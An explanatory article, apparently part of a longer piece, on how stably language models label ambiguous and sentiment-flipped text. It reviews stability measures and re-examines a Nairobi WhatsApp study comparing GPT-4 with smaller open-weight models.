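# How stable language models' readings of ambiguous and sentiment-flipped text are, and how frontier and smaller open-weight models compare

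## What interpretive stability is, and which models are being compared

A language model has interpretive stability if it keeps the same reading of a text when nothing relevant changes and revises it correctly when the meaning changes. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers often test for stability with sentiment labelling, in which a person or a program marks a text as positive, negative or neutral.

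A member of a health-focused WhatsApp group for young people in Nairobi wrote: "Hello, guys yani mko tu na mmenyamaza??" The mix of English and Swahili means roughly "Hello guys, you are online and you are quiet?" Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, had two young Kenyans label the message. One marked it negative, noting disappointment and shock at the silence, while the other marked it neutral because the writer seemed concerned and curious. Both annotators were fluent in the group's language, and both judged the message without seeing the conversation around it.

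Suppose a language model labels such a message "negative". Nobody can call that wrong with much confidence. But if the model answers "neutral" when someone repeats the question, and "negative" again when someone rewords it slightly, its label depends on something other than the message. A stable model would give the same label every time, or report every time that the message supports both readings. If somebody then rewrote the message so that the writer was plainly delighted to find everyone online and chatting, a stable model would answer "positive".

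### Sentiment, ambiguity and the flipped rewrite

Ochieng and colleagues treat sentiment as an expression of intent that depends on context, but their annotators still needed rules for labelling it. Frustration, sadness, criticism or distress counted as negative ("I am tired!!!"). Joy, support, pride or optimism counted as positive. Information, routine talk and ordinary greetings counted as neutral ("When are you coming?").

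An ambiguous text supports more than one reading. Ochieng and colleagues include texts whose sentiment is unclear or underspecified, and texts on which fluent annotators disagree about tone or social context. They don't count a text as ambiguous just because a reader fails to understand the language. They print five disputed messages, and in four of them one annotator chose neutral. For example, one annotator read "U can't see the future but God can" as a plain remark and the other read it as a reassurance. They also disagreed about whether "Yes I eat too much iz it normal" expressed a worry or just asked a question. The annotators chose opposite labels only for the fifth message, a piece of teasing that one read as ridicule and the other as amusement. Five chosen examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that people disagree more about whether a message expresses a feeling than about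 which feeling it expresses.

In practice, researchers find ambiguous texts by looking for disagreement between annotators, and how much they find depends on the procedure as well as the texts. The Nairobi annotators first labelled 100 messages together and met regularly to settle hard cases. They disagreed on 76 of 6,197 messages, about 1 per cent. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators and counted every post without a unanimous label as ambiguous, which came to 37 per cent of its Mexican political posts. Having a third annotator explains only a little of that difference, so the rest must come from the texts and from how the annotators worked.

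The Kenyan annotators knew Swahili and Sheng, the urban slang of the Nairobi messages, so their disagreements were about tone. A model with poor Swahili may change its label for the same message because it handles the words badly, and those changes would look just like shifts between two sound readings.

A sentiment-flipped rewrite, which the research papers call a counterfactual, turns a positive text negative, or the reverse, while keeping its topic and style. Sometimes a tiny edit is enough, as when *Napenda wazo lako* ("I like your idea") becomes *Sipendi wazo lako* ("I dislike your idea"). Other messages need more rewriting, as when "Just tell me to stop embarrassing you" became "Just say it, so I continue praising you". A writer can flip the sentiment by adding or removing a negation, swapping a key word ("useful advice" to "terrible advice"), exchanging an emoji or changing the tone.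 The starting text has to be positive or negative, since a neutral text has no opposite.

Flipping a text's sentiment without changing anything else is hard. In one message from Nairobi, someone complained, half in Swahili, of a cough and a painful chest. The rewrite described a recovery and was entirely in English, so a model that labels it correctly may do so because the language is easier.

### Holding a reading and following a shift

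To be stable, a model must give the same verdict when only chance or wording changes, and reverse it when the sentiment reverses. These two requirements are in tension.

A language model normally generates its answer with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. Users can often reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature, which Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues set to zero for labelling. Even at temperature zero, the wording of the question can still change the answer. "Classify this message" and "Which label fits this message best?" mean the same thing, so a model that answers them differently has an unstable reading of the message.

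A model can meet either demand and fail the other completely. A program that answers "neutral" to everything would never change its answer. It would be right about 75 per cent of the time on the Nairobi data, where 4,574 of the 6,121 messages on which the annotators agreed are neutral, but it would mislabel all 1,547 sentiment-flipped rewrites. A program that only looks for negations would catch the change from *Napenda* to *Sipendi*, but it would also change its answer when someone added a harmless "not" to the question.

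The same examples show how stability differs from accuracy. "Kama hauko school shindaapo" translates as "If you're not in school, stay there", and among young Kenyans it is often a put-down. A model that misses the convention might label it neutral every time, which would be stable but wrong. Accuracy can also hide a lot of instability. If a model labels 80 per cent of texts correctly on each of two days but makes its mistakes on entirely different texts, its labels have changed on 40 per cent of the texts even though its score is the same.

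Accuracy is even less well defined for ambiguous texts, because people disagree about the right answer. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues score models on disputed posts against a single consolidated label. A model that consistently gives the outvoted annotator's reading is therefore marked wrong, even though a native speaker read the post the same way. A low score means the model often disagreed with the consolidated labels, but its readings may still be stable.

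When a text divides people, variation in a model's answers may reflect that division, which is useful to a researcher who asks the question many times and looks at the whole distribution. An ordinary user asks once, gets one label and can't see the spread. For that user, a model that names both readings is more useful than one that picks between them at random, and a model can name both consistently.

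### The claim, and three differences inside it

Ochieng and colleagues tested seven large language models (LLMs). In the abstract of their August 2025 paper, they described "top-tier LLMs demonstrating interpretive stability", whereas open models "often falter under ambiguity or sentiment shifts". Their top-tier models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They define sentiment and ambiguity but don't define interpretive stability separately, and they use the term "interpretive robustness" instead in their conclusion.

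The abstract contrasts top-tier models with open ones, but in the discussion the authors attribute the GPT-4 models' stability to scale and stronger instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). These explanations predict different results for a large, well-trained open model, which should be stable if size and training matter but unstable if openness is the problem. Any comparison of frontier models (the most capable at a given date) with smaller open-weight ones mixes three factors: model size, whether the developer released the model, and when the developer trained it.

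A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whatever its size, while a proprietary model is available only through its developer's service. Open weights alone do not make a model open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included that information.

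Releasing a model's weights does not change how it reads text, so GPT-4 would label the Nairobi messages the same way if OpenAI published its weights. Openness can still matter indirectly, because people often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, raises the possibility that poor hosting makes some open models look worse than they are.

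The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, which gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters in general:

| What mainly differs | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, both proprietary, March 2026 | 156 and 146 |
| Openness | GPT-5.5 (proprietary) and Kimi K2.6 (open-weight), both April 2026 | 158 and 152 |
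| Age | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-4 (March 2023), both proprietary | 158 and 126 |

These pairs are not controlled comparisons. OpenAI does not publish parameter counts for these models, so GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 may also differ in size. The uncertainty ranges overlap in the first two rows but are far apart in the third. Three years of progress made a bigger difference than size or openness did in these pairs. Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2024, scores 120, close to the 122 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The index does not measure how steadily a model reads ambiguous messages, so a model could gain thirty points without becoming steadier. Still, comparing old models with new ones, or small with large, shows little about the effect of openness.

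### Large open-weight models now

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model overall was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than that of the model it is catching. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

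Other estimates of the gap are similar. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on data on how long a task models can complete. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), gives two to five months, citing a report by the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and found on 3 December 2026 that the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.

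All of these estimates may understate how far open models lag. Edwards and Emberson point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and that the leading companies do not always release their most capable systems. *how far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But even a lag of eight months is much shorter than the three and a half years between GPT-4 and the proprietary models of late 2026.

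Those include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which all came out in November and are not available to download, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Large open-weight models include Mistral Large 4, as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company released the model's weights in October. Newer small open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April. The "27B" and "31B" in their names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

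The two sentiment-flip studies used none of these models, and neither tested a large open-weight model. The GPT-4 family, which Ochieng and colleagues called top-tier, dates from 2023, and Mistral-7B, one of the open models they compared with it, came out that September. The largest open-weight model in their study, Gemma-3-27B, has 27 billion parameters, about one thirty-seventh as many as Mistral Large 4. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues, who reused the design in November 2026, compared the proprietary GPT-4.1-mini with two open-weight models of 8 billion parameters each. They found GPT-4.1-mini the most stable of the three but warn against treating this as a general comparison of proprietary and open-weight models.

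## How stability is measured

One way to test a model's stability is to repeat a question about a set of posts and count how often the label stays the same. Another is to reverse the sentiment of the posts and count how often the label reverses too. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model and posts. Researchers have a handful of measures for these tests, all of them incomplete.

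### Repeating the question

Repeat agreement is the simplest measure. Suppose a model labels one post k times and gives label c on n_c of those runs. The share of pairs of runs that match is

agreement = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (k(k − 1))

where Σ means a sum over all the labels. Researchers then average this over the posts. With two runs, it is simply the share of posts that got the same label twice. Repeat agreement misses whether the label was right, so a model that always repeats its mistakes scores perfectly.

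The change rate is the share of posts whose label changes. When a model gets the same question twice, the change rate equals one minus the repeat agreement, but it also works when the second question rewords or challenges the first. But it counts a move from "negative" to "neutral" the same as a move from "negative" to "positive", and a correction the same as a new mistake.

Running a model twice on the same text often misses instability in its labels. A model that labels a post "negative" nine times in ten will give the same label in both runs 82 per cent of the time. Five runs would all match 59 per cent of the time.

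Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) used many more runs in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate one restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The reviewer loved the food but complained at length about the noise. GPT-4o answered 0.4 on 63 runs and 0.5 on 18, and its other answers lay between 0.3 and 0.6. The full counts in the preprint imply that two runs picked at random would match 43 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, 71 per cent of the answers were 0.4, but the answers still ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. This shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, but one mixed review can't show how often answers differ in general.

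Normalised entropy describes the whole spread of answers in one number. If a model gives label c in a share p_c of its runs and has K labels to choose from, then

normalised entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c / log K

Normalized entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all the labels. For GPT-4o's 100 ratings, it is 0.61 if K includes only the seven scores the model gave, but 0.39 if K includes all 21 scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies offered the same choice of answers. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. A model that alternates between 0.35 and 0.45 gets the same value as one that alternates between 0 and 1.

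Some agreement happens by chance. A program that ignored the posts and answered "neutral" at random 80 per cent of the time, and "negative" otherwise, would match itself on 68 per cent of posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = Σ p_c q_c

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, while p_c and q_c are the shares of label c in the first and second runs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of runs. Its p_o is the average agreement over all pairs of runs, and its p_e is Σ p_c², where p_c is now the share of label c across all runs. Researchers also use both formulas for human annotators. Kappa becomes unreliable when almost every post gets the same label, because p_e is then close to 1 and one or two changed labels can shift kappa substantially.

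When a model's answers change after a question is reworded, some of them might have changed even if the same question had been repeated. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues had Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, give each review of one restaurant both a number and a label. Some reviews that it labelled negative got fairly high scores. They attributed the mismatch to both the different wording of the two questions and the randomness in the model's answers. To separate the two, they would have needed to ask each question twice and subtract the rate at which answers changed between repeats.

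### Comparing answers with intended labels

F1 measures how well a model's labels match the intended ones. For a label such as "negative", let TP be the number of posts that correctly get the label, FP the number that get it wrongly, and FN the number that should have got it but didn't. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Researchers usually average F1 over the labels, which causes problems when one label never occurs, as in the Mexican election posts. They measure stability by subtracting the F1 in a changed condition from the F1 in the original one. This difference doesn't show changes that cancel out, because a model can fix ten old mistakes and make ten new ones without any drop in F1. F1 alone also doesn't show how often a model gave no valid label, so the Nairobi study also uses coverage and an "effective F1".

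For sentiment-flipped rewrites, the most direct measure is

following the shift = rewrites that get the intended opposite label / all rewrites

This measure doesn't account for whether the model labeled the original post correctly. A stricter version counts a success only when the model labels both the original and the rewrite correctly.

Researchers were using flip tests on older language programs well before ChatGPT. The idea of changing only what matters comes from linguistics, where a minimal pair is two words that differ by one sound and mean different things. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Workers swapped adjectives, added a hint of sarcasm or changed 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A small neural network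 trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3 per cent of originals correctly but only 55.7 per cent of rewrites, little better than guessing. When trained on rewrites alone, it labelled 89.1 per cent of rewrites correctly but only 62.5 per cent of originals. The network had been relying on clues such as a film's genre, which often accompany praise or criticism but don't express either. BERT, a more advanced model of the time, lost less accuracy when tested on the kind of review it hadn't been trained on.

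When two workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter, so the result of a flip test may depend on who revises the reviews.

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had language researchers write the changes instead. They also introduced the stricter score, contrast consistency. BERT labelled 93.8 per cent of the original film reviews and 84.2 per cent of the rewrites correctly, but it got both members of a pair right only 77.8 per cent of the time. The researchers themselves scored 94.3 and 93.9 per cent, so the two versions were about equally hard for people. They advise against checking a model's answers while writing the changes, because this would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses. They also warn that the test can reveal misreadings but that passing it proves little,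 because no set of rewrites covers everything a model might misread.

A month later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a toolkit that tests whether a model's answers stay the same or change as they should. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet to an airline. Its directional tests make changes that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not raise its sentiment score. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8 per cent of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6 per cent of the tests that added negative phrases, while Microsoft's failed 7.0 and 0.8 per cent. But a program that gave every tweet the same score would pass all of these tests. Reversing a text's sentiment is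 a harder test because the model has to give the opposite label.

### An invented example with ten posts

Suppose ten posts complain about something, and each has a rewrite that turns the complaint into praise. Two hypothetical models label them. Model A always answers "negative." Model B labels all ten posts negative at first, but changes two to neutral when asked again. It labels nine of the rewrites positive and one neutral.

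| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 100% | 80% |
| Change rate on repeats | 0% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | undefined | 0 |
| Average normalised entropy (two runs, three labels) | 0 | 0.13 |
| F1 for "negative" on the posts, first run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 for "positive" on the rewrites | 0 | 0.95 |
| Drop in F1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Following the shift | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

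Model A has higher repeat agreement than model B and labels every original post correctly, but when a post's sentiment is flipped, its label never changes to match. Anyone who tested only the original posts would choose model A over model B.

Kappa doesn't help here. Model A's expected agreement is 100 per cent, so the formula divides zero by zero. Model B used only one label on the first run, so its expected agreement is 80 per cent, the same as its actual agreement, and its kappa is 0. If five of the ten posts had been praise, and B had labelled all ten correctly before changing one complaint and one piece of praise to neutral, it would still have changed two labels out of ten, but its kappa would be 0.67.

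With that mixed set, model A would also appear to follow five of the ten flips, because "negative" is the right label for praise rewritten as a complaint. Researchers can reveal this by reporting positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive flips separately.

### Defining stability before measuring it

Repeat agreement misjudges the two models because it covers only half of what stability means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators often choose a test before they have properly defined what it should measure. They want evaluators to learn from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meanings people dispute.

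Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that links the term to things people can observe. Measurement instruments are the tools and procedures, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and measurements are the numbers they produce. Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two stereotyping benchmarks whose creators defined stereotypes only broadly, so crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

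The background concept of interpretive stability is the loose idea that a model interprets text consistently. A systematised concept would specify which changes to a text or question should leave the label unchanged and which should reverse it. Ochieng and colleagues give no such definition, so readers have to infer one from the tests.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether an instrument is valid, and three are especially useful here. Content validity means the instrument covers the important parts of the concept. Repeat agreement alone does not cover them. Discriminant validity means the instrument isn't measuring something else. If most posts are neutral, a low change rate may only show that a model tends to answer "neutral". Predictive validity means the measurements predict what they should, such as which answers will be wrong.

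Wallach and colleagues argue that checking instruments against labelled data, which some researchers say they already do, is only one narrow test of validity. This test is even weaker for ambiguous texts, because the labels themselves are disputed. Some also defend current evaluations as widely used and good enough, but Wallach and colleagues argue that a higher standard is needed now that so many people rely on AI systems. They acknowledge that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work.

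The position paper illustrates its framework with examples but doesn't test whether the framework leads to better evaluations. The framework also can't settle which definition is right. Two teams might write down different lists of irrelevant changes and then rank the same models differently, though readers could see why from the lists.

### Separating several readings from wavering

A model's answers may vary because a text has several sound readings, or because the model wavers on a single reading. Repeat agreement, change rate, kappa and normalised entropy cannot tell these apart. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers a way to do it. If R is the model's reply and I is the reading of the text, then

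H(R) = I(R;I) + H(R|I)

H(R) is the entropy of all the replies together, not divided by log K. H(R|I) is the average entropy that remains when the reading is fixed, so it measures how much replies vary within a single reading. The mutual information, I(R;I), is how much knowing the reading narrows down the reply, so it measures the variation that comes from having several readings.

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply this equation by adding clarifications to a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might say that the country is the United States, and others would name other countries. They collect the model's answers to each clarified question and compare how much the answers vary between versions with how much they vary within each version. An older method varies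 the model instead of the question. They imitated that method by changing the worked examples they gave to ChatGPT, but the imitation barely separated ambiguous questions from clear ones.

The disputed Nairobi message "U can't see the future but God can", which could be a plain remark or a reassurance, illustrates how the split works. In this hypothetical example, the two readings are equally likely and three invented models label the message. Entropy is measured in bits, and two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit.

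| Model | Reply if it is a remark | Reply if it is a reassurance | Total spread | From the readings | From wavering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | always neutral | always positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | half neutral, half positive | half neutral, half positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 90% neutral, 10% positive | 10% neutral, 90% positive | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Over both readings, models C and D each answer "neutral" half the time and "positive" half the time. A researcher can't tell from the labels alone that C always gives the same answer for a given reading while D is guessing. To separate variation between readings from variation within them, the researcher has to know which reading each reply belongs to, and so has to list the readings in advance.

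The list also has to include the plausible readings and leave out far-fetched ones. If a researcher missed the second reading and asked model C only about the message as written, all of its spread would count as wavering. If the researcher added a far-fetched reading and the model followed it, the message would look more ambiguous than it is. Hou and colleagues accept a related limit, because they treat the leftover spread as a sign of what the model doesn't know by assuming that ambiguity in the question is the only other source of uncertainty.

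In sentiment tests, telling a model that the writer is offering reassurance almost gives away the label, so even a model that can't understand the message would look stable. Describing the situation would be safer, for example by adding the message that came before.

### A test on medical database questions

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) tries to make the same distinction in text-to-SQL systems, which turn everyday questions into database queries. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to the patients' age now or at diagnosis. If the answers vary because of this ambiguity, the system should ask the user what they meant. If they vary even when the meaning is clear, a person should check the query.

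The CLUES method starts from a list of readings and has a model produce several answers for each one. A second language model then judges how similar the readings are to each other, and does the same for the answers. The ambiguity score measures how much the readings differ. The instability score measures how much the answers still differ after accounting for differences between the readings.

CLUES doesn't use the equation above, and its two scores don't add up to the total spread. Its version of entropy works on degrees of similarity instead of counts of labels, and simple subtraction fails for it. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi subtracted the ambiguity score from the entropy of readings and answers together, they got a negative amount of instability in 37 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the data. They use a matrix operation called the Schur complement instead:

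S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + ε𝟏)⁻¹ W_IR

W_RR holds the similarities between answers, and W_II holds those between readings. W_IR and W_RI record which answer came from which reading, and ε𝟏 is a tiny addition that makes the calculation possible. S is what remains of the similarity between answers after accounting for the readings. The instability score is the entropy of S, corrected to rule out negative values.

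If the instability score works, it should predict wrong answers better than the total spread does. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tested this on 109 questions about patient records, using five models at four temperatures. Each model wrote three queries for each of three readings of a question. The table gives each model's range over the four temperatures. The two prediction columns show how often a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

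| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Prediction from total spread | Prediction from instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 53–55% | 0.61–0.63 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 72–76% | 0.60–0.62 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 74–79% | 0.55–0.64 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | proprietary | 78–79% | 0.58–0.63 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | proprietary | 89–93% | 0.62–0.71 | 0.59–0.72 |

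Across all models, the instability score reached 0.76 and the total spread 0.60. Instability was the better predictor in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and temperature, and the exceptions were all Gemini 3 Pro. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi think this model's errors were mostly consistently wrong answers, which no measure of how much answers vary can detect. Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy calls for some caution because the model also wrote the alternative readings and their reference queries. The gap between the two measures was smaller on two sets of general-knowledge questions that came with their own lists of readings (0.63 against 0.55, and 0.64 against 0.57).

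Instability lost its advantage over total spread when the system had to generate its own readings. It scored 0.65 and total spread scored 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Poorer lists of readings may explain this, but Ziletti and D'Ambrosi also scored the answers differently in this test and had only 95 errors. Ambiguity and instability were still useful together, since the quarter of cases with high values of both contained 48 of the 95 errors.

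This last test also directly compares the models' stability. On questions they answered correctly, the open-weight models had instability scores of 0.113 (GPT-OSS), 0.062 (Kimi K2) and 0.046 (Qwen3), while the proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 0.002. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi gave the models relevant material retrieved for each question, the open-weight scores fell to 0.030, 0.025 and 0.006, and the proprietary scores did not change. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi suggest that the proprietary models already had enough knowledge of the field. If so, much of the open-weight models' extra instability came from missing knowledge, which a user can partly supply.

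## The Nairobi health-group experiment

The claim that top-tier models are stable while open ones often falter comes from an experiment on WhatsApp messages. The messages were written by young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements, in two health groups moderated by a medical facilitator. Ochieng and colleagues had seven models label the messages. They then had GPT-4 reverse the sentiment of every message that expressed a feeling, and had the same models label the rewrites. The two GPT-4 models kept their high scores, while four of the five open-weight models lost about half of theirs. Those four lost points because they returned no label for more than half of the rewrites. The labels they did return were nearly always the intended ones.

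### The messages and the models

The researchers kept all the emojis, abbreviations and misspellings. The two annotators, aged 20 to 24, spent a month labelling the 6,197 messages. They agreed on 6,121, of which 4,574 were neutral, 1,196 positive and 351 negative.

Those counts depend heavily on the labelling rules. In *Beyond Metrics*, Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had tested seven models on the same chats, using older labels. They dropped messages of fewer than three words, and only 80 of the remaining 3,719 were labelled positive. The older rules reserved "positive" for strong feelings and excluded greetings, whereas the newer ones also count support, pride and optimism. Some of the extra positive messages may be short ones such as "Hahaha", which the earlier study left out. Even so, a model whose readings of these chats did not change could score well under one set of rules and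 poorly under the other.

The 2025 experiment used GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-32k and five open-weight models: Gemma-3-27B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and Phi-4. Each model got definitions of the three labels and some worked examples. It had to return a label, the keywords behind it, a short explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 5, all in JSON, a format that programs can read. Coverage is the share of messages for which a model returned a valid label.

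Neither larger nor closed models consistently did better on the 6,121 agreed messages. GPT-4-32k and Mistral-7B had the highest average F1, at 0.90, followed by Gemma-3-27B (0.89), GPT-4-Turbo and Phi-4 (both 0.88) and OpenChat-3.5 (0.86). Only LLaMA-3-8B was far behind, at 0.77, mainly because it did badly on negative messages.

But the scores behind these averages are inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo has an F1 of 0.98 for positive messages, 0.92 for negative ones and 0.75 for neutral ones. To score 0.75 on neutral messages, it would have had to label at least 1,700 of them positive or negative. Each of those mistakes would also count against its positive or negative score, and F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.92 are possible only with about 130 mistakes or fewer.

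Ochieng and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the three scores. They may have scored each label only on the messages that belonged under it, which would leave out messages wrongly given that label. If so, GPT-4-Turbo labelled about 40 per cent of the neutral messages as positive or negative, the highest rate of the seven models, and Mistral-7B about 15 per cent. The flip test contains no neutral messages, so it doesn't penalise this error.

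### GPT-4 as writer and selector

GPT-4 wrote three sentiment-flipped versions of each of the 1,547 positive and negative messages, with instructions to change only what was necessary and keep the informal tone. A second prompt had GPT-4 choose the version that reversed the sentiment most effectively while still sounding like a real WhatsApp message, and label that version's sentiment. Nobody checked these choices independently. Because most of the original messages were positive, 1,196 of the chosen versions were meant to be negative and 351 positive.

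Six people then judged a sample of 50 rewrites, answering yes or no to four questions. GPT-4 served as an automated judge and answered the same questions. The scores are the average share of yes answers.

| Question | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rewrite fluent? | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Does it sound natural? | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Is the flip in sentiment clear? | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Is the rest of the meaning intact? | 0.78 | 0.58 |

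People were much stricter than GPT-4 about whether the rewrites sounded natural and whether the sentiment had clearly flipped. Ochieng and colleagues write that people were also stricter about whether the rest of the meaning was preserved, but their own figures show that GPT-4 was stricter on this, judging that 42 per cent of the rewrites had changed more than the sentiment.

If the score of 0.79 holds for the whole set, the flip is unclear in about 325 of the 1,547 rewrites. A sample of 50 is small, so the real number could easily be 150 higher or lower. An unclear rewrite can still lean the intended way, but a careful reader might reasonably label some of them "neutral", and the test would mark that answer wrong.

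GPT-4 had the most trouble turning positive messages negative, and it often made them too negative. One person wrote to a friend, "hope you will be coming visiting I enjoyed your company alot". In GPT-4's version, the writer wants the friend to stay away because hanging out was "more exhausting than enjoyable". GPT-4 also misread some of the mixed Swahili and English. It changed "But kulinice", which means "but it was nice", to "but kulinice was disappointing", apparently because it read the Swahili-English verb as a noun. In many other messages, it replaced local shorthand with standard Swahili or English.

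More than three-quarters of the rewrites go from positive to negative, the direction in which GPT-4 tended to exaggerate. Blunt complaints in standard language are probably easier to label than the messages they replaced. Consistent with this, six of the seven models, all except Phi-4, had a higher F1 on the rewrites they labelled than on the originals.

### Scores before and after the flip

Ochieng and colleagues compare the models on what they call effective F1, which is F1 multiplied by coverage. The table shows their main result next to the underlying figures from their appendix. "Before" means the 1,547 originals and "after" means the rewrites.

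| Model | Effective F1 before | Effective F1 after | F1 before | F1 after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 0.940 | 0.786 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.940 | 0.466 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 100% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.892 | 0.466 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 95.9% | 47.6% |
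| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.910 | 0.441 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 100% | 47.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.783 | 0.349 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.2% | 37.6% |

The result looks decisive on Effective F1 alone. Gemma-3-27B starts close to the GPT-4 models and ends at less than half their score. Ochieng and colleagues attribute the large drops to both wrong and missing labels, and take the drops as evidence that open-weight models are brittle when tone or phrasing changes.

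The other columns support a different interpretation, which the paper doesn't discuss. F1 went up for Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and LLaMA-3-8B, so wrong labels explain none of the drop. Gemma-3-27B's effective F1 is 0.98 × 0.476 = 0.466. Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-7B had the same F1 as the GPT-4 models on the rewrites they labelled, both positive and negative. They may have labelled the easier half, so the matching scores don't prove that they are as good as GPT-4, but the experiment doesn't show that they misread the flipped messages.

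Phi-4 is the only model that clearly did worse after the flip. It labelled nearly every rewrite, and its F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Its F1 for negative messages stayed at 0.90, while its F1 for positive ones dropped from 0.97 to 0.67. Ochieng and colleagues found that GPT-4's positive rewrites were smoother and more culturally appropriate than its negative ones, so Phi-4 may have labelled the blunt complaints correctly but missed the gentler praise. The overall F1 gives both classes equal weight, although there were only 351 positive rewrites and 1,196 negative ones. Weighting by the number of messages would raise Phi-4's score after the flip to about 0.85.

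Effective F1 also penalises missing labels harshly. The ordinary F1 formula can count them as messages that should have been labelled but weren't. If the missing labels were spread evenly over positive and negative rewrites, Gemma-3-27B would then score about 0.63. Multiplying by coverage instead gives 0.47, which is closer to the share of all rewrites that the model labelled correctly.

### What the missing labels could hide

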